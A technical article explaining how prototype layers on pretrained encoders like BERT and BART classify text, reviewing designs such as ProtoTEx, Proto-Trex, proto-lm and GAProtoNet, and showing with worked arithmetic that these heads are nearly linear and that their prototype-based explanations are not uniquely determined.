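# Prototype Layers on Pretrained Transformer Encoders for Text Classification

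## Pretrained encoders, classification heads and prototypes

A prototype layer is added on top of a pretrained language model so that a text classifier can explain its decisions by pointing to examples. Text classification assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed set, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a sentence in a news article contains propaganda. An ordinary classifier turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes the label directly from it. A classifier with a prototype layer first compares the vector with a set of learned vectors, called prototypes, and computes the label from those comparisons alone. Each prototype should stand for a group of similar training texts. The explanation consists of training texts close to the prototypes that most influenced the label. For example, a negative label for a review is explained by showing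 negative reviews that it resembles.

The designers of such classifiers claim that the explanations accurately reflect how the model decides and that providing them does not reduce accuracy. Both claims depend on the encoder beneath the prototype layer, which performs nearly all of the computation.

### From text to vectors

The standard example of a pretrained encoder is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which Google researchers released in two sizes, one with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and one with 24 layers and 340 million.

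BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. It replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers (1,024 in the larger model). This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one that marks which of two input sentences it belongs to, since some tasks use a pair of sentences.

The vectors then pass through the layers in sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention computes, for each token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the text, and combines information from them in those proportions. A small network then processes each token's result separately. The word "sharp" starts with the same token vector in "a sharp knife" and "sharp criticism", but after a dozen layers its vectors in the two phrases differ because each carries information about the surrounding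 words. The last layer therefore outputs one contextual vector per token.

Pretraining an encoder requires no labels. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, using two tasks. The main task was to predict 15% of the tokens, most of which were masked. The other was to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. BERT uses context from both directions, whereas in GPT models each token's vector depends only on that token and those to its left, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text.

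### One vector for the whole text

A classifier usually needs one vector per text, whatever the text's length. This vector is called the pooled embedding, and there are several ways to compute it.

BERT puts an extra classification token, CLS, which corresponds to no word, in front of every input. Self-attention adds information from the rest of the text to this token's vector, and the classifier takes the final vector as input. Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence without further training on a task.

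*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compared three pooling methods: taking the CLS vector, the mean of all the output vectors, or their coordinate-wise maximum. It made the mean the default. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that, on semantic similarity tests, averaging the outputs of BERT without fine-tuning did worse than averaging older word vectors that ignore context, and the CLS vector did worse still. After fine-tuning, the CLS vector was only slightly worse than the mean. The pooling method therefore matters much more for a frozen encoder, where only the layers on top are trained, than for a fine-tuned one.

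BART, another common base for prototype models, has an encoder that reads the text in both directions and a decoder that produces text from left to right. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, classify a text by feeding it to both halves, adding an end-of-sequence token, and using that token's final vector from the decoder, which can draw on everything before it. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *PROTOTEX*, report that their BART baseline instead uses the end-of-sequence vector from the encoder. If that description is exact, "BART-large" in their comparison refers only to the encoder, and the published classification scores for the full model are not the baseline for their prototype model.

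Pooling can also be learned. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) passes each token's vector through a small extra layer to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the vectors. The tokens with the highest weights contribute most to the text's vector, and a reader can see which tokens they are.

### The linear head

The last component of an ordinary classifier is small. A linear head holds one weight vector for each class. It multiplies the pooled embedding by that weight vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The sum is the class score (many papers call it a logit). If $h$ is the pooled embedding and $w_k$ the weight vector of class $k$, the score is $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

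$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a review scores 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.82 and 0.18. This step never changes the ranking of the classes.

For two classes on the smaller BERT, the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with the encoder's 110 million. The head's weights are the only new parameters that Devlin and colleagues add for a classification task. Fine-tuning starts from the encoder's pretrained weights and adjusts the head and encoder together to raise the probability of the correct labels. On their standard set of language-understanding tasks, three passes over the training data were enough.

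The resulting classifier is accurate but hard to interpret. One can compute exactly how much each of the embedding's 768 coordinates contributed to a score, but the coordinates have no agreed meaning, so their contributions don't explain the prediction. The same encoder with this linear head is the baseline for judging prototype designs. A prototype head replaces the linear head with a prototype layer, which measures how close the embedding is to each prototype, followed by a linear layer that turns those measurements into class scores.

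### Case-based reasoning and the image models

Reasoning from cases is an old idea in artificial intelligence, and people do it routinely, as when a doctor compares a scan with scans of known tumours. A case-based classifier labels a new item by its similarity to items that are already labelled, and those similar items serve as the explanation for the label.

Prototype layers for text classification inherit their design from Li, Liu and colleagues' *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017, published at AAAI in 2018). They objected to post hoc explanations, which researchers create through a separate modelling effort after training a network. It may be easy to produce several such explanations that are convincing but conflicting and incorrect. Li and colleagues wanted the explanation to be part of the network's computation.

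Their network for handwritten digits compresses each image into a vector of 40 numbers, measures the squared distance from that vector to each of 15 prototype vectors, and computes the ten class scores as weighted sums of those distances. In the simplest case, with one prototype per class and fixed weights, this means choosing the class of the nearest prototype. With learned weights, every distance contributes to every class score. Extra terms in the training objective keep the prototypes near real encoded images. A decoder turns 40-number vectors back into images, so people can view each prototype as a picture. An ambiguous 9 should lie near prototypes that look like a 4 as well as those that look like a 9.

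This network reached 99.22% accuracy on the test images, and an ordinary convolutional network of similar size reached 99.23%. This is good evidence that the prototype layer did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. Almost every reasonable network does well on these digits, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about harder tasks.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network for the harder problem of telling apart 200 species of birds. Each prototype in ProtoPNet stands for part of an image, such as a head or a wing bar. The network divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, compares every prototype with every patch, and keeps the best match for each prototype. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 with the prototype for that species' head and 1.447 with the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's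 head.

The other change was to drop the decoder, which, according to Chen and colleagues, failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet uses projection instead. At intervals during training, it replaces each prototype vector with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same class. Each prototype then corresponds to an actual patch, which can be displayed without decoding.

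Projection matters even more for text than for photographs, because a point in an encoder's vector space does not generally correspond to any sentence. Several text designs use projection or something close to it. Others leave the prototype where training put it and display its nearest training texts, which links the prototype to those texts more loosely.

"Prototype" has a different meaning in few-shot learning, where a model must recognise a class from a handful of examples. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), each class has one prototype, the average of its embedded examples. In Li's network and its descendants, prototypes are parameters learned in training, and a class can have many of them. Their designers want each prototype to resemble a real example that a person can inspect.

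### The designs for text

By the time transformers arrived in this line of work, other researchers had already carried prototypes over to recurrent networks, an older type of model for sequences. The main designs on pretrained transformers then appeared in this order:

- Proto-Trex (2021), from Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, compares either whole sentences or selected groups of words with prototypes, and lets users remove or replace a prototype they find unhelpful.
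- ProtoTEx (2022), the model of Das and colleagues, puts Li's architecture on BART to detect propaganda, and reserves one prototype for sentences whose only common feature is that they contain none.
- proto-lm (2023), the model of Xie and colleagues, combines the learned pooling described above with an equal number of prototypes for each class, and runs on BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained relative of BERT) and BART.
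- GAProtoNet (2024), which Wen (2025), in *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, summarises, replaces the fixed distance formula with graph attention, a learned way of weighting the links between a text and the prototypes near it.
- ProtoLens (2024, published at the ACL conference in 2025) matches prototypes with spans inside a text, so that the explanation can be shorter than a sentence.
- ProtoSiTex (2025) extends prototypes to multi-label classification, where one text can carry several labels at once.

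### Faithful by design, and free of charge

The definition of faithfulness used in this literature comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which both Das and colleagues and Xie and colleagues cite. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. People may find an explanation convincing even if it has nothing to do with what the model computed.

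Das and colleagues write that explanations drawn from the prototypes are "faithful by design". The class scores come from a linear layer whose only inputs are the distances to the prototypes, and they set the layer's constant term to zero so that all the information passes through the prototypes. They argue that the prototypes with the largest contributions are therefore what produced the decision, so no second model is needed to explain it.

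This argument seems right about the final layer, but the definition refers to the whole model, including the 12 or 24 encoder layers that produce the distances. The argument does not explain why the encoder put a text where it did. A hotel review might land near a prototype for complaints about staff because the guest complained about the staff, or because angry reviews in the training data tended to be long or to name a particular chain. In either case, the distance would be the same, and the reader would see the same training reviews beside it.

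Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness sets a potentially unrealistic bar, and they call for a graded one. By that standard, a prototype explanation could describe the last step exactly and still reveal little about the rest of the computation. How much it reveals about the rest has to be measured, even when the explanation is described as faithful "by design".

Studies disagree on whether prototype models classify text as accurately as black-box models. Das and colleagues report no loss in classification performance, and Friedrich and colleagues find their networks on par with BERT and GPT baselines. Xie and colleagues make the strongest claim, taking their results as proof that no trade-off exists. Wen, who also builds prototype models, says that existing prototype approaches to text classification still trail the original black-box model, and gives that gap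 as the reason for developing GAProtoNet.

Even when a prototype layer matches the accuracy of a standard classification head, it's unclear how much the prototypes contribute. Fine-tuning can move the encoder's representations of different classes so far apart that almost any sensible head will probably separate them. The equal accuracy would then be due to the encoder, which the prototypes don't explain.

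## How a prototype layer turns an embedding into a prediction

A prototype head takes the same pooled embedding as a linear head, written $x$ here and $h$ in the linear head's formula. It stores $m$ prototypes, $p_1$ to $p_m$, each a vector of the same length as $x$, and a weight matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $K$ classes and one column for each prototype. Training sets the prototypes and weights, which are then the same for every text.

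In ProtoTEx, the head first computes the squared distance from the embedding to each prototype:

$$d_j = \lVert x - p_j \rVert^2$$

This means subtracting the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, squaring the differences and adding them up. From here on the head uses only these distances, which in the experiments of Das and colleagues came to 20 numbers per text. A linear layer without a constant term then multiplies each distance by a weight and adds up the products:

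$$z_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j$$

Finally, softmax converts the class scores $z_1$ to $z_K$ into probabilities.

The claim that the explanation is built in rests on the second formula. The score of class $k$ is exactly the sum of $m$ terms $W_{kj} d_j$, where each term is the contribution of prototype $j$ to class $k$. Leaving out the constant term seems to make no difference, since Das and colleagues got the same results with and without it in early experiments with normalised distances.

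### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the task is to label reviews positive or negative. A review has the embedding $x = (1, 2)$. The head has two positive prototypes, at $(1,1)$ and $(3,2)$, and two negative ones, at $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The squared distances are:

- to $(1,1)$: $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$
- to $(3,2)$: $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$
- to $(-1,0)$: $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$
- to $(0,-1)$: $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$

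A small distance means a close match, so a prototype's weight for its own class should be negative. The simplest choice is −1 for the prototype's own class and 0 for the other class. The positive score is then −1 − 4 = −5 and the negative score is −8 − 10 = −18. Softmax converts this difference of 13 into a probability of about 0.999998 for the positive class.

Taken literally, this arithmetic means the review is labeled positive because it is far from the negative prototypes. They contribute +18 to the winning margin of 13, while the positive prototypes contribute −5. The largest single contribution in magnitude is the −10 from $(0,-1)$, which lowered the negative class's score. The natural way to explain the prediction would be to show training reviews near $(1,1)$, the closest prototype, but its contribution of −1 is the smallest of the four in magnitude.

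Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to both of a prototype's weights does not change the probabilities for any text. If we add 1 to every weight in the example, the positive class has weights of 0 on the positive prototypes and 1 on the negative ones, so it scores 18 and the negative class scores 5. The margin is still 13, but the positive score now comes entirely from the negative prototypes instead of the positive ones.

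So a contribution to one class score is exact, but partly an accident of which equivalent weights training happened to reach. The contributions to the margin (−1, −4, +8 and +10) are the same in both heads, which makes them safer to report. (With these weights, one can even rewrite the margin as a linear function of $x$.)

Das and colleagues instead choose which prototypes to show by ranking them by proximity to the text. The analysis code in their repository, *utils.py*, also picks the prototypes with the smallest distances, without using the weights. The paper calls these prototypes the most influential in the decision, but influence also depends on the weights, so the nearest prototypes are not necessarily the most influential.

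The trained network computes the weighted sum of distances, but the paper's intuition fits a slightly different classifier. Das and colleagues write that closer prototypes become more "activated", with larger outputs from the prototype layer. But the layer outputs distances, which get smaller as a prototype gets closer. Their appendix describes a soft clustering in which each prototype's share of the decision is inversely proportional to its distance. With the squared distances above, the shares would be 0.68, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.07, and the nearest prototype would dominate.

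### A restaurant review from Yelp

Proto-Trex converts distances into similarities, so that a larger number means a closer match. Friedrich and colleagues print the arithmetic for one review: "I really like the good food and kind service here." The encoder is Sentence-BERT, and the head has ten prototypes, five per class. These four contributed most to the positive label:

| Prototype | What its review praises | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
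|---|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | A hidden gem, friends, good times | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| P4 | Delicious food, great service | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| P6 | Welcoming place, great food and servers | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| P2 | High quality, amazing service | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The most similar prototype, P6, matches the query on both food and service but makes only the third-largest contribution. P8's review mentions neither, yet P8 contributes the most, almost half of the total for these four prototypes, because its weight is nearly seven times that of P6.

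The weights are the same for every text. This model uses cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so P6 can never contribute more than 1.21. P8 contributes more than that once its similarity reaches 0.15, so it will outrank P6 for almost any review that looks even slightly positive. The order of the list therefore depends on the head's weights at least as much as on this particular review.

The explanation describes the head accurately, but a reader who assumes the first example is the text most similar to the query will be misled. Sorting by similarity would put a more convincing review first but describe the computation less accurately.

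Friedrich and colleagues also show the list after pruning, which trims prototype texts longer than two sentences or 15 tokens. P8 drops out of the top four, and P4 now contributes the most, at 4.22. P4's text and its similarity of 0.84 are unchanged, but its weight rose from 3.04 to 5.02. Accuracy on Yelp was 93.64% both before and after pruning, so two equally accurate heads on the same encoder relied most on different prototypes to predict the same label. One query doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that the weights, and therefore the explanation, can change considerably without changing accuracy.

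The same reversal occurs in the version of Proto-Trex that compares groups of words, where a prototype with similarity 0.43 and weight 17.13 ranks above one with similarity 0.56 and weight 12.14.

### Distances and similarities

The designs differ in how they measure closeness. The table below shows the results of four closeness functions on the two-dimensional example, with each prototype given a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The distances in the table are already negated.

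| Function | (1,1) | (3,2) | (−1,0) | (0,−1) | Positive score | Negative score | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared distance | −1 | −4 | −8 | −10 | −5 | −18 | 0.999998 |
| Minus distance | −1 | −2 | −2.83 | −3.16 | −3 | −5.99 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.45 | −0.89 | 1.82 | −1.34 | 0.96 |
| One over distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

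The probabilities are a weak basis for comparing these heads, because training can rescale the weights and make any of them more or less confident. The heads differ more meaningfully in which prototypes contribute most. Squaring the distance enlarges the terms of distant prototypes, whereas taking the reciprocal shrinks them, so the closest prototype contributes most when weights are equal. Of the four, only the reciprocal and the cosine give a close match a large positive value, which is what a reader expects from an explanation by similar cases.

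The formula in the ProtoTEx paper uses the squared distance, but the published code computes the unsquared distance and then either scales it by a constant or normalises it. Das and colleagues state in the repository that they wrote this code to reproduce the paper's results, so the reported scores may well come from unsquared distances.

The code also concatenates the encoder's output vectors for all tokens instead of pooling them, and compares the result with prototypes of the same length. This matches the fifth token of a text with the fifth position of a prototype, so the distance probably depends on text length and word order as well as content.

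Friedrich and colleagues tried both cosine similarity and the unsquared distance. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so $(1,2)$ and $(10,20)$ get identical scores, while any distance treats them as far apart. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this makes cosine similarity more robust, and report that it trained faster. On Yelp, it was more accurate for all five encoders, by 0.28 to 0.76 percentage points. The smallest gain, for the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP, is well within the variation between runs (87.16 ± 1.56 against 86.88 ± 1.47). Cosine similarity looks like a sensible default, but the choice hardly affects accuracy.

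In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues obtain similarities by "inverting" the distance, but they give no formula. If they mean the reciprocal, as in the last row of the table, the similarity grows without limit as a text approaches a prototype, so an implementation would need a small constant to keep it finite.

Proto-lm also has far more prototypes than the other designs. Xie and colleagues ran several experiments with 1,000 or more, whereas Proto-Trex has 10 and ProtoTEx 20. With 1,000 prototypes, a class score is an exact sum of 1,000 terms, too many for a person to read. In their study with human annotators, Xie and colleagues showed the five most similar prototypes, which would be 0.5% of those terms. Even though the sum is exact, whether five are enough to explain a score depends on how unevenly the contributions are spread.

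### Normalising the distances

Das and colleagues apply instance normalisation before the linear layer, mainly to keep different prototypes from settling near the same few training texts. For each text, the head subtracts the mean distance to all the prototypes from each distance, then divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the distances 1, 4, 8 and 10 have a mean of 5.75 and a standard deviation of about 3.49, so they become −1.36, −0.50, 0.64 and 1.22. With the original weights, the positive class now scores 1.86 and the negative class −1.86, so the probability of "positive" is about 0.98.

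After normalisation, the class scores are still exact sums, but their terms no longer show how close the text is to the prototypes overall. A text with distances of 101, 104, 108 and 110 gets the same normalised values as the review above, and so the same probabilities, although it is far from every prototype. The explanation would also present the nearest training texts in the same way for both, even though those nearest to the distant text are not similar to it. A user would need to see the raw distances to notice.

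Each term also depends on all the others. Deleting the prototype at $(0,-1)$ and normalising again lowers the contribution of $(1,1)$ to the positive score from 1.36 to 1.16 and that of $(3,2)$ from 0.50 to 0.12, though neither prototype has moved. In the plain version, deleting one prototype does not change the other contributions.

Normalised distances always add up to zero, so adding the same number to every weight in a class's row does not change that class's score. This adds to the ambiguity seen in the worked example. The weights (−1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both give the positive class a score of 1.86, but the score comes from the positive prototypes with the first set and from the negative ones with the second. The contributions to the margin also differ between equivalent heads, so the remedy that worked for raw distances fails here. The contributions are exact for the trained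 weights, but other weights would have given identical predictions with different contributions.

### Evidence against a class

A head can support a class because the text resembles that class's prototypes or because it does not resemble those of other classes. People find the second kind of evidence harder to follow. Calling a review positive because it is unlike certain complaints is a weaker explanation than pointing to similar praise.

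Friedrich and colleagues try to rule it out, following ProtoPNet, by restricting the sign of the weights in the last layer. The paper writes the restriction as $\min(w, 0)$, which would leave only zero or negative weights. That makes no sense when the inputs are similarities, and the Yelp example has weights as high as 8.07, so they presumably meant $\max(w, 0)$. With non-negative weights, resemblance to a negative prototype can't lower the positive score, but it can raise the negative score. Because the label depends on the difference between the two scores, evidence against a class still affects the decision.

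In proto-lm, Xie and colleagues keep this kind of evidence. Following ProtoPNet, they start each weight at 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. In the reciprocal version of the worked example, these starting weights raise the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.78. They describe no restriction on how training may change the weights afterwards. They explain one "Very Positive" prediction partly by the text's lack of similarity to "Negative" and "Very Negative" prototypes.

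ProtoTEx handles tasks where one class may have no features of its own. In propaganda detection, a sentence is negative because it contains no propaganda, and it can be about anything. Das and colleagues compare this with web search, where an irrelevant page is one that lacks the relevant content. Without a prototype for the negative class, the head can recognise it only by large distances to the propaganda prototypes. ProtoTEx therefore uses one prototype for the whole negative class and 19 for propaganda.

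The simple weights of the worked example would fail with such an imbalance. Suppose a sentence is at a squared distance of 4 from each of the 19 propaganda prototypes and 10 from the negative one. With weights of −1, propaganda scores −76 and the negative class −10, so the head would choose the negative class even though the sentence is closer to every propaganda prototype. Either the learned weights or the normalisation must correct for the unequal number of prototypes. With normalisation and the same weights, the label depends only on whether the negative prototype is farther from the sentence than the average prototype.

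Without a negative prototype, Das and colleagues' model reached a macro F1 of 0.62 (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the classes). With one, it reached 0.69 without normalisation and 0.75 with it. The rise from 0.62 to 0.69 can't be credited to the negative prototype alone, because they also changed the training procedure. They found that, as intended, negative sentences lie closest to the negative prototype and propaganda sentences to the others.

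The negative prototype is less useful for explaining a prediction than for making it. Das and colleagues show users five training sentences, one for each of the top five prototypes. Only one prototype is negative, so when the model classifies a sentence as free of propaganda, at least four of those five prototypes represent propaganda. If the fifth is the negative prototype, its example resembles the input mainly in that it also lacks propaganda.

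### Attention in place of distance

*GAProtoNet* (Wen, Tan and Weber, 2024) departs furthest from this arithmetic. It treats the text and the prototypes as nodes of a graph and learns which prototypes to connect to the text, and how strongly. It does this in four attention heads in parallel. Each head $i$ has its own learned matrices, which turn the embedding into a query vector $q_i$ and each prototype into a key vector $k_{ij}$.

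The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the length of the key vector and passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_{ij}}{\text{length of } k_{ij}}\right)$$

Here "length" means the number of coordinates. The attention head discards every prototype whose score is not above a threshold and divides the remaining scores by their sum, which gives shares $\gamma_{ij}$. If three prototypes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the first two stay, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. (As with instance normalisation, only relative closeness survives: a single prototype that barely passes gets a share of 1.) The attention head then mixes the key vectors in those proportions:

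$$r_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \gamma_{ij}\, k_{ij}$$

GAProtoNet joins the vectors $r_1$ to $r_4$ end to end and passes them to an output layer, which computes the class scores.

If the output layer is linear, the class score can still be written as an exact sum. Let $u_{ci}$ be the part of class $c$'s weights that applies to attention head $i$. Apart from any constant, the class score is the sum of $\gamma_{ij}\,(u_{ci} \cdot k_{ij})$ over all attention heads and active prototypes. The share $\gamma_{ij}$ corresponds to the similarity in Proto-Trex, and the dot product corresponds to the weight. Wen and colleagues explain decisions with the prototypes and their attention scores, which is like showing the similarity column of the Yelp table without the weights. As P8 showed, including the weights can completely change the order of the list.

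In GAProtoNet, the text influences the output only through the shares, because the key vectors are the same for every text once training ends. With 20 prototypes and four attention heads, there are 80 shares, compared with 20 numbers for a head that passes on only distances. Wen and colleagues justify their design by arguing that such a head may lose essential information from the encoder, but GAProtoNet has the same kind of bottleneck, only wider. Its learned comparison may well be better than a fixed distance formula.

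Their case study is a positive Yelp review of a cheap, crowded diner. Eleven of the 20 prototypes are active in at least one attention head. Wen and colleagues read the first head as covering service and price, the second service, the third food and the fourth waiting time. The fourth head activates three complaints about slow service or long waits, and one review that calls the food worth the queue. These matches are plausible because the diner review also warns of a wait.

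The second attention head fits its label less well. The diner review never mentions service, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the model infers a favourable view of the service from implicit cues. But three of the six prototypes this head activates don't mention service either. They praise food, prices or happy-hour deals. The head may instead respond to general approval of a restaurant, and we can't tell from the list of active prototypes which explanation is right.

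## How a prototype layer differs from an ordinary linear layer

A prototype head computes every class score from comparisons with examples. For two of the closeness functions above, cosine similarity and squared distance, multiplying out these comparisons gives a linear classifier or something very close to one. Apart from one special case that has a published derivation, the algebra below doesn't come from the papers on text classification, but it is short enough to check by hand.

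### Cosine similarity

Write $\hat{x}$ for the embedding divided by its length, and $\hat{p}_j$ for prototype $j$ divided by its length. The cosine similarity of the two is the dot product $\hat{x} \cdot \hat{p}_j$, so the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj}\,(\hat{x} \cdot \hat{p}_j) = \hat{x} \cdot v_k, \qquad v_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj}\,\hat{p}_j$$

The vector $v_k$ is the weighted sum of the normalised prototypes. It doesn't depend on the text, so one can compute it once after training and then discard the prototypes. In the worked example, with weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 otherwise, $v$ is about (1.54, 1.26) for the positive class and (−1, −1) for the negative class. The dot products of these vectors with the normalised review vector are 1.82 and −1.34, the same scores as before.

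A prototype head that scores each class by a weighted sum of cosine similarities is equivalent to a linear head applied to the normalised embedding. With two classes, ten prototypes and 768-dimensional embeddings, the prototype head stores 7,700 numbers, but a linear head with 1,536 weights can make the same predictions. Normalisation affects only confidence, because dividing an embedding by its length can't change which class scores highest. The boundary between two classes is therefore also flat in the original embedding space and, without a constant term, passes through the origin.

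### Squared distance

A squared distance expands into three parts:

$$\lVert x - p_j \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,p_j \cdot x + \lVert p_j \rVert^2$$

Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$z_k = s_k \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\Big(\sum_j W_{kj}\,p_j\Big)\cdot x + \sum_j W_{kj} \lVert p_j \rVert^2, \qquad s_k = \sum_j W_{kj}$$

The second part is a linear function of the embedding and the third is a constant. Only the first part, a multiple of the embedding's squared length, makes this head differ from a linear one. If the total weight $s_k$ is the same for every class, the first part is also the same for every class and cancels in the softmax.

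*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* derives the special case of one prototype $c_k$ per class and a fixed weight of −1. The classifier is then a linear head with weight vector $2c_k$ and constant $-c_k \cdot c_k$. Squared distance worked well in the paper's experiments despite this, and the paper's hypothesis is that the embedding function can learn all the non-linearity the task requires. That seems even more plausible for a fine-tuned transformer than for the paper's small image networks. (The same paper found squared distance much better than cosine similarity, and conjectured that this was because a class average is the best single representative under squared distance but not under cosine. The text designs learn their prototypes instead of averaging, so that reason doesn't carry over to them.)

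When the totals $s_k$ differ, the boundary between two classes is a sphere. For example, with 19 propaganda prototypes and one negative prototype, each with a weight of −1 for its own class, the totals are −19 and −1, so the propaganda score minus the negative score contains the term $-18\lVert x \rVert^2$. The head can then predict propaganda only inside a ball, and it assigns every embedding with a large enough norm to the negative class. Learned weights can correct this. In effect, squared distances add at most one extra input to a linear head, $\lVert x \rVert^2$.

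### What normalisation does in ProtoTEx

Both of the training algorithms that Das and colleagues print, and their published code, apply instance normalisation before the linear layer. With squared distances, subtracting the average removes $\lVert x \rVert^2$, because it appears equally in every distance:

$$d_j - \bar{d} = -2\,(p_j - \bar{p}) \cdot x + \lVert p_j \rVert^2 - \text{average of } \lVert p \rVert^2$$

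Here $\bar{d}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the average distance and the average prototype. The head divides by the standard deviation of the distances, which varies from text to text but is positive and the same for all classes. This division can change the head's confidence but not the order of the scores, so the boundary between any two classes is flat, whatever the weights. The boundary is flat only because the head has no constant term. A constant that differed between classes would bend it slightly.

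The published code uses unsquared distances, so the cancellation is only approximate there. The approximation is better when the prototypes are farther away. In the earlier normalisation example, leaving out the squaring changes the normalised values by less than 0.01 for the distant text (squared distances from 101 to 110), but by up to 0.2 for the nearby review (from 1 to 10). Whenever a text is about equally far from all the prototypes, the code's version is close to linear too.

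Das and colleagues' ProtoTEx model scored higher with normalisation than without it, even though the version without normalisation can draw curved boundaries as well as flat ones. Normalisation also changes how training proceeds, so this isn't a clean test of whether boundary shape matters, but it gives no sign that the head needed the extra flexibility.

ProtoTEx's code concatenates the vectors of all the tokens, so the linear head equivalent to its prototype layer has separate weights for each position in the text. The BART baseline instead applies its linear layer to one token's vector.

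### Different prototypes, same predictions

The worked example had positive prototypes at (1,1) and (3,2), negative ones at (−1,0) and (0,−1), and a weight of −1 for each prototype's own class. Expanding the squares gives the difference between the positive and the negative score for any embedding $(x_1, x_2)$:

$$z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}} = 10x_1 + 8x_2 - 13$$

For the review at (1,2) this is 10 + 16 − 13 = 13, as before. If we replace the positive prototypes with (2.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 2.5), their sum is still (4,3) and their squared lengths still add up to 15. The formula uses only these two quantities from the positive prototypes, so every text gets the same scores as before. However, the prototype nearest to the review is now (1.5, 2.5), at a squared distance of 0.5.

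We can also shift all four prototypes in a direction that does not change the formula's result. Shifting each by (8, −10) gives the last row of this table.

| Head | Positive prototypes | Negative prototypes | Squared distances from the review | Nearest prototype | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1,1), (3,2) | (−1,0), (0,−1) | 1, 4, 8, 10 | (1,1), positive | 13 |
| Rotated | (1.5,2.5), (2.5,0.5) | (−1,0), (0,−1) | 0.5, 4.5, 8, 10 | (1.5,2.5), positive | 13 |
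| Shifted | (9,−9), (11,−8) | (7,−10), (8,−11) | 185, 200, 180, 218 | (7,−10), negative | 13 |

All three heads give every text the same probabilities. But if the nearest prototype is used to explain the prediction, the explanation is one kind of praise in the original head, another kind in the rotated head, and a complaint in the shifted head. The positive prototypes' contributions to the margin also change, from −1 and −4 in the original head to −0.5 and −4.5 in the rotated one.

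The rotated head is one of infinitely many with the same scores, because rotating the two original positive prototypes around their midpoint, (2, 1.5), by any angle leaves the scores unchanged. Real embeddings have more dimensions, so there are many more ways to move the prototypes. With equal weights, a class score depends only on the sum of the class's prototypes (768 numbers) and the sum of their squared lengths (one number). Ten prototypes have 7,680 coordinates, which leaves 6,911 independent ways to move them slightly without changing a score.

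With cosine similarity, the prototypes can also change without changing the predictions, and the weights can change with them. Two prototypes, one 30 degrees to each side of $v_k$, each with weight 1, add up to the same vector as two at 60 degrees, each with weight 1.73. So even the predictions on every possible text do not determine which prototypes the head contains.

### How far training narrows the choice

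Training optimises more than the predictions, so it can favour one set of prototypes over another. Das and colleagues add two clustering losses. One penalises the distance from each prototype to its nearest training text, and the other penalises the distance from each training text to its nearest prototype. These losses rule out the shifted head because its prototypes are far from every review.

These two losses may not distinguish between the other two heads. Suppose the training set has six reviews: positive ones at (1,1), (3,2), (1.5,2.5) and (2.5,0.5), and negative ones at (−1,0) and (0,−1). In both heads, every prototype coincides with a review, so the first loss is zero. The second loss is also equal, because in each head four reviews coincide with a prototype and the other two are at a squared distance of 2.5 from the nearest one. The classification loss is the same because the predictions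 are the same. The two heads therefore have the same total training loss, and the explanation of the review at (1,2) still depends on which head training happened to reach.

Projection doesn't break this tie, because every prototype already sits on a training review of its own class. The diversity loss that Friedrich and colleagues use to keep prototypes apart doesn't break it either, at least if it uses ordinary distance, because each prototype's distance to its nearest neighbour is the same in both heads.

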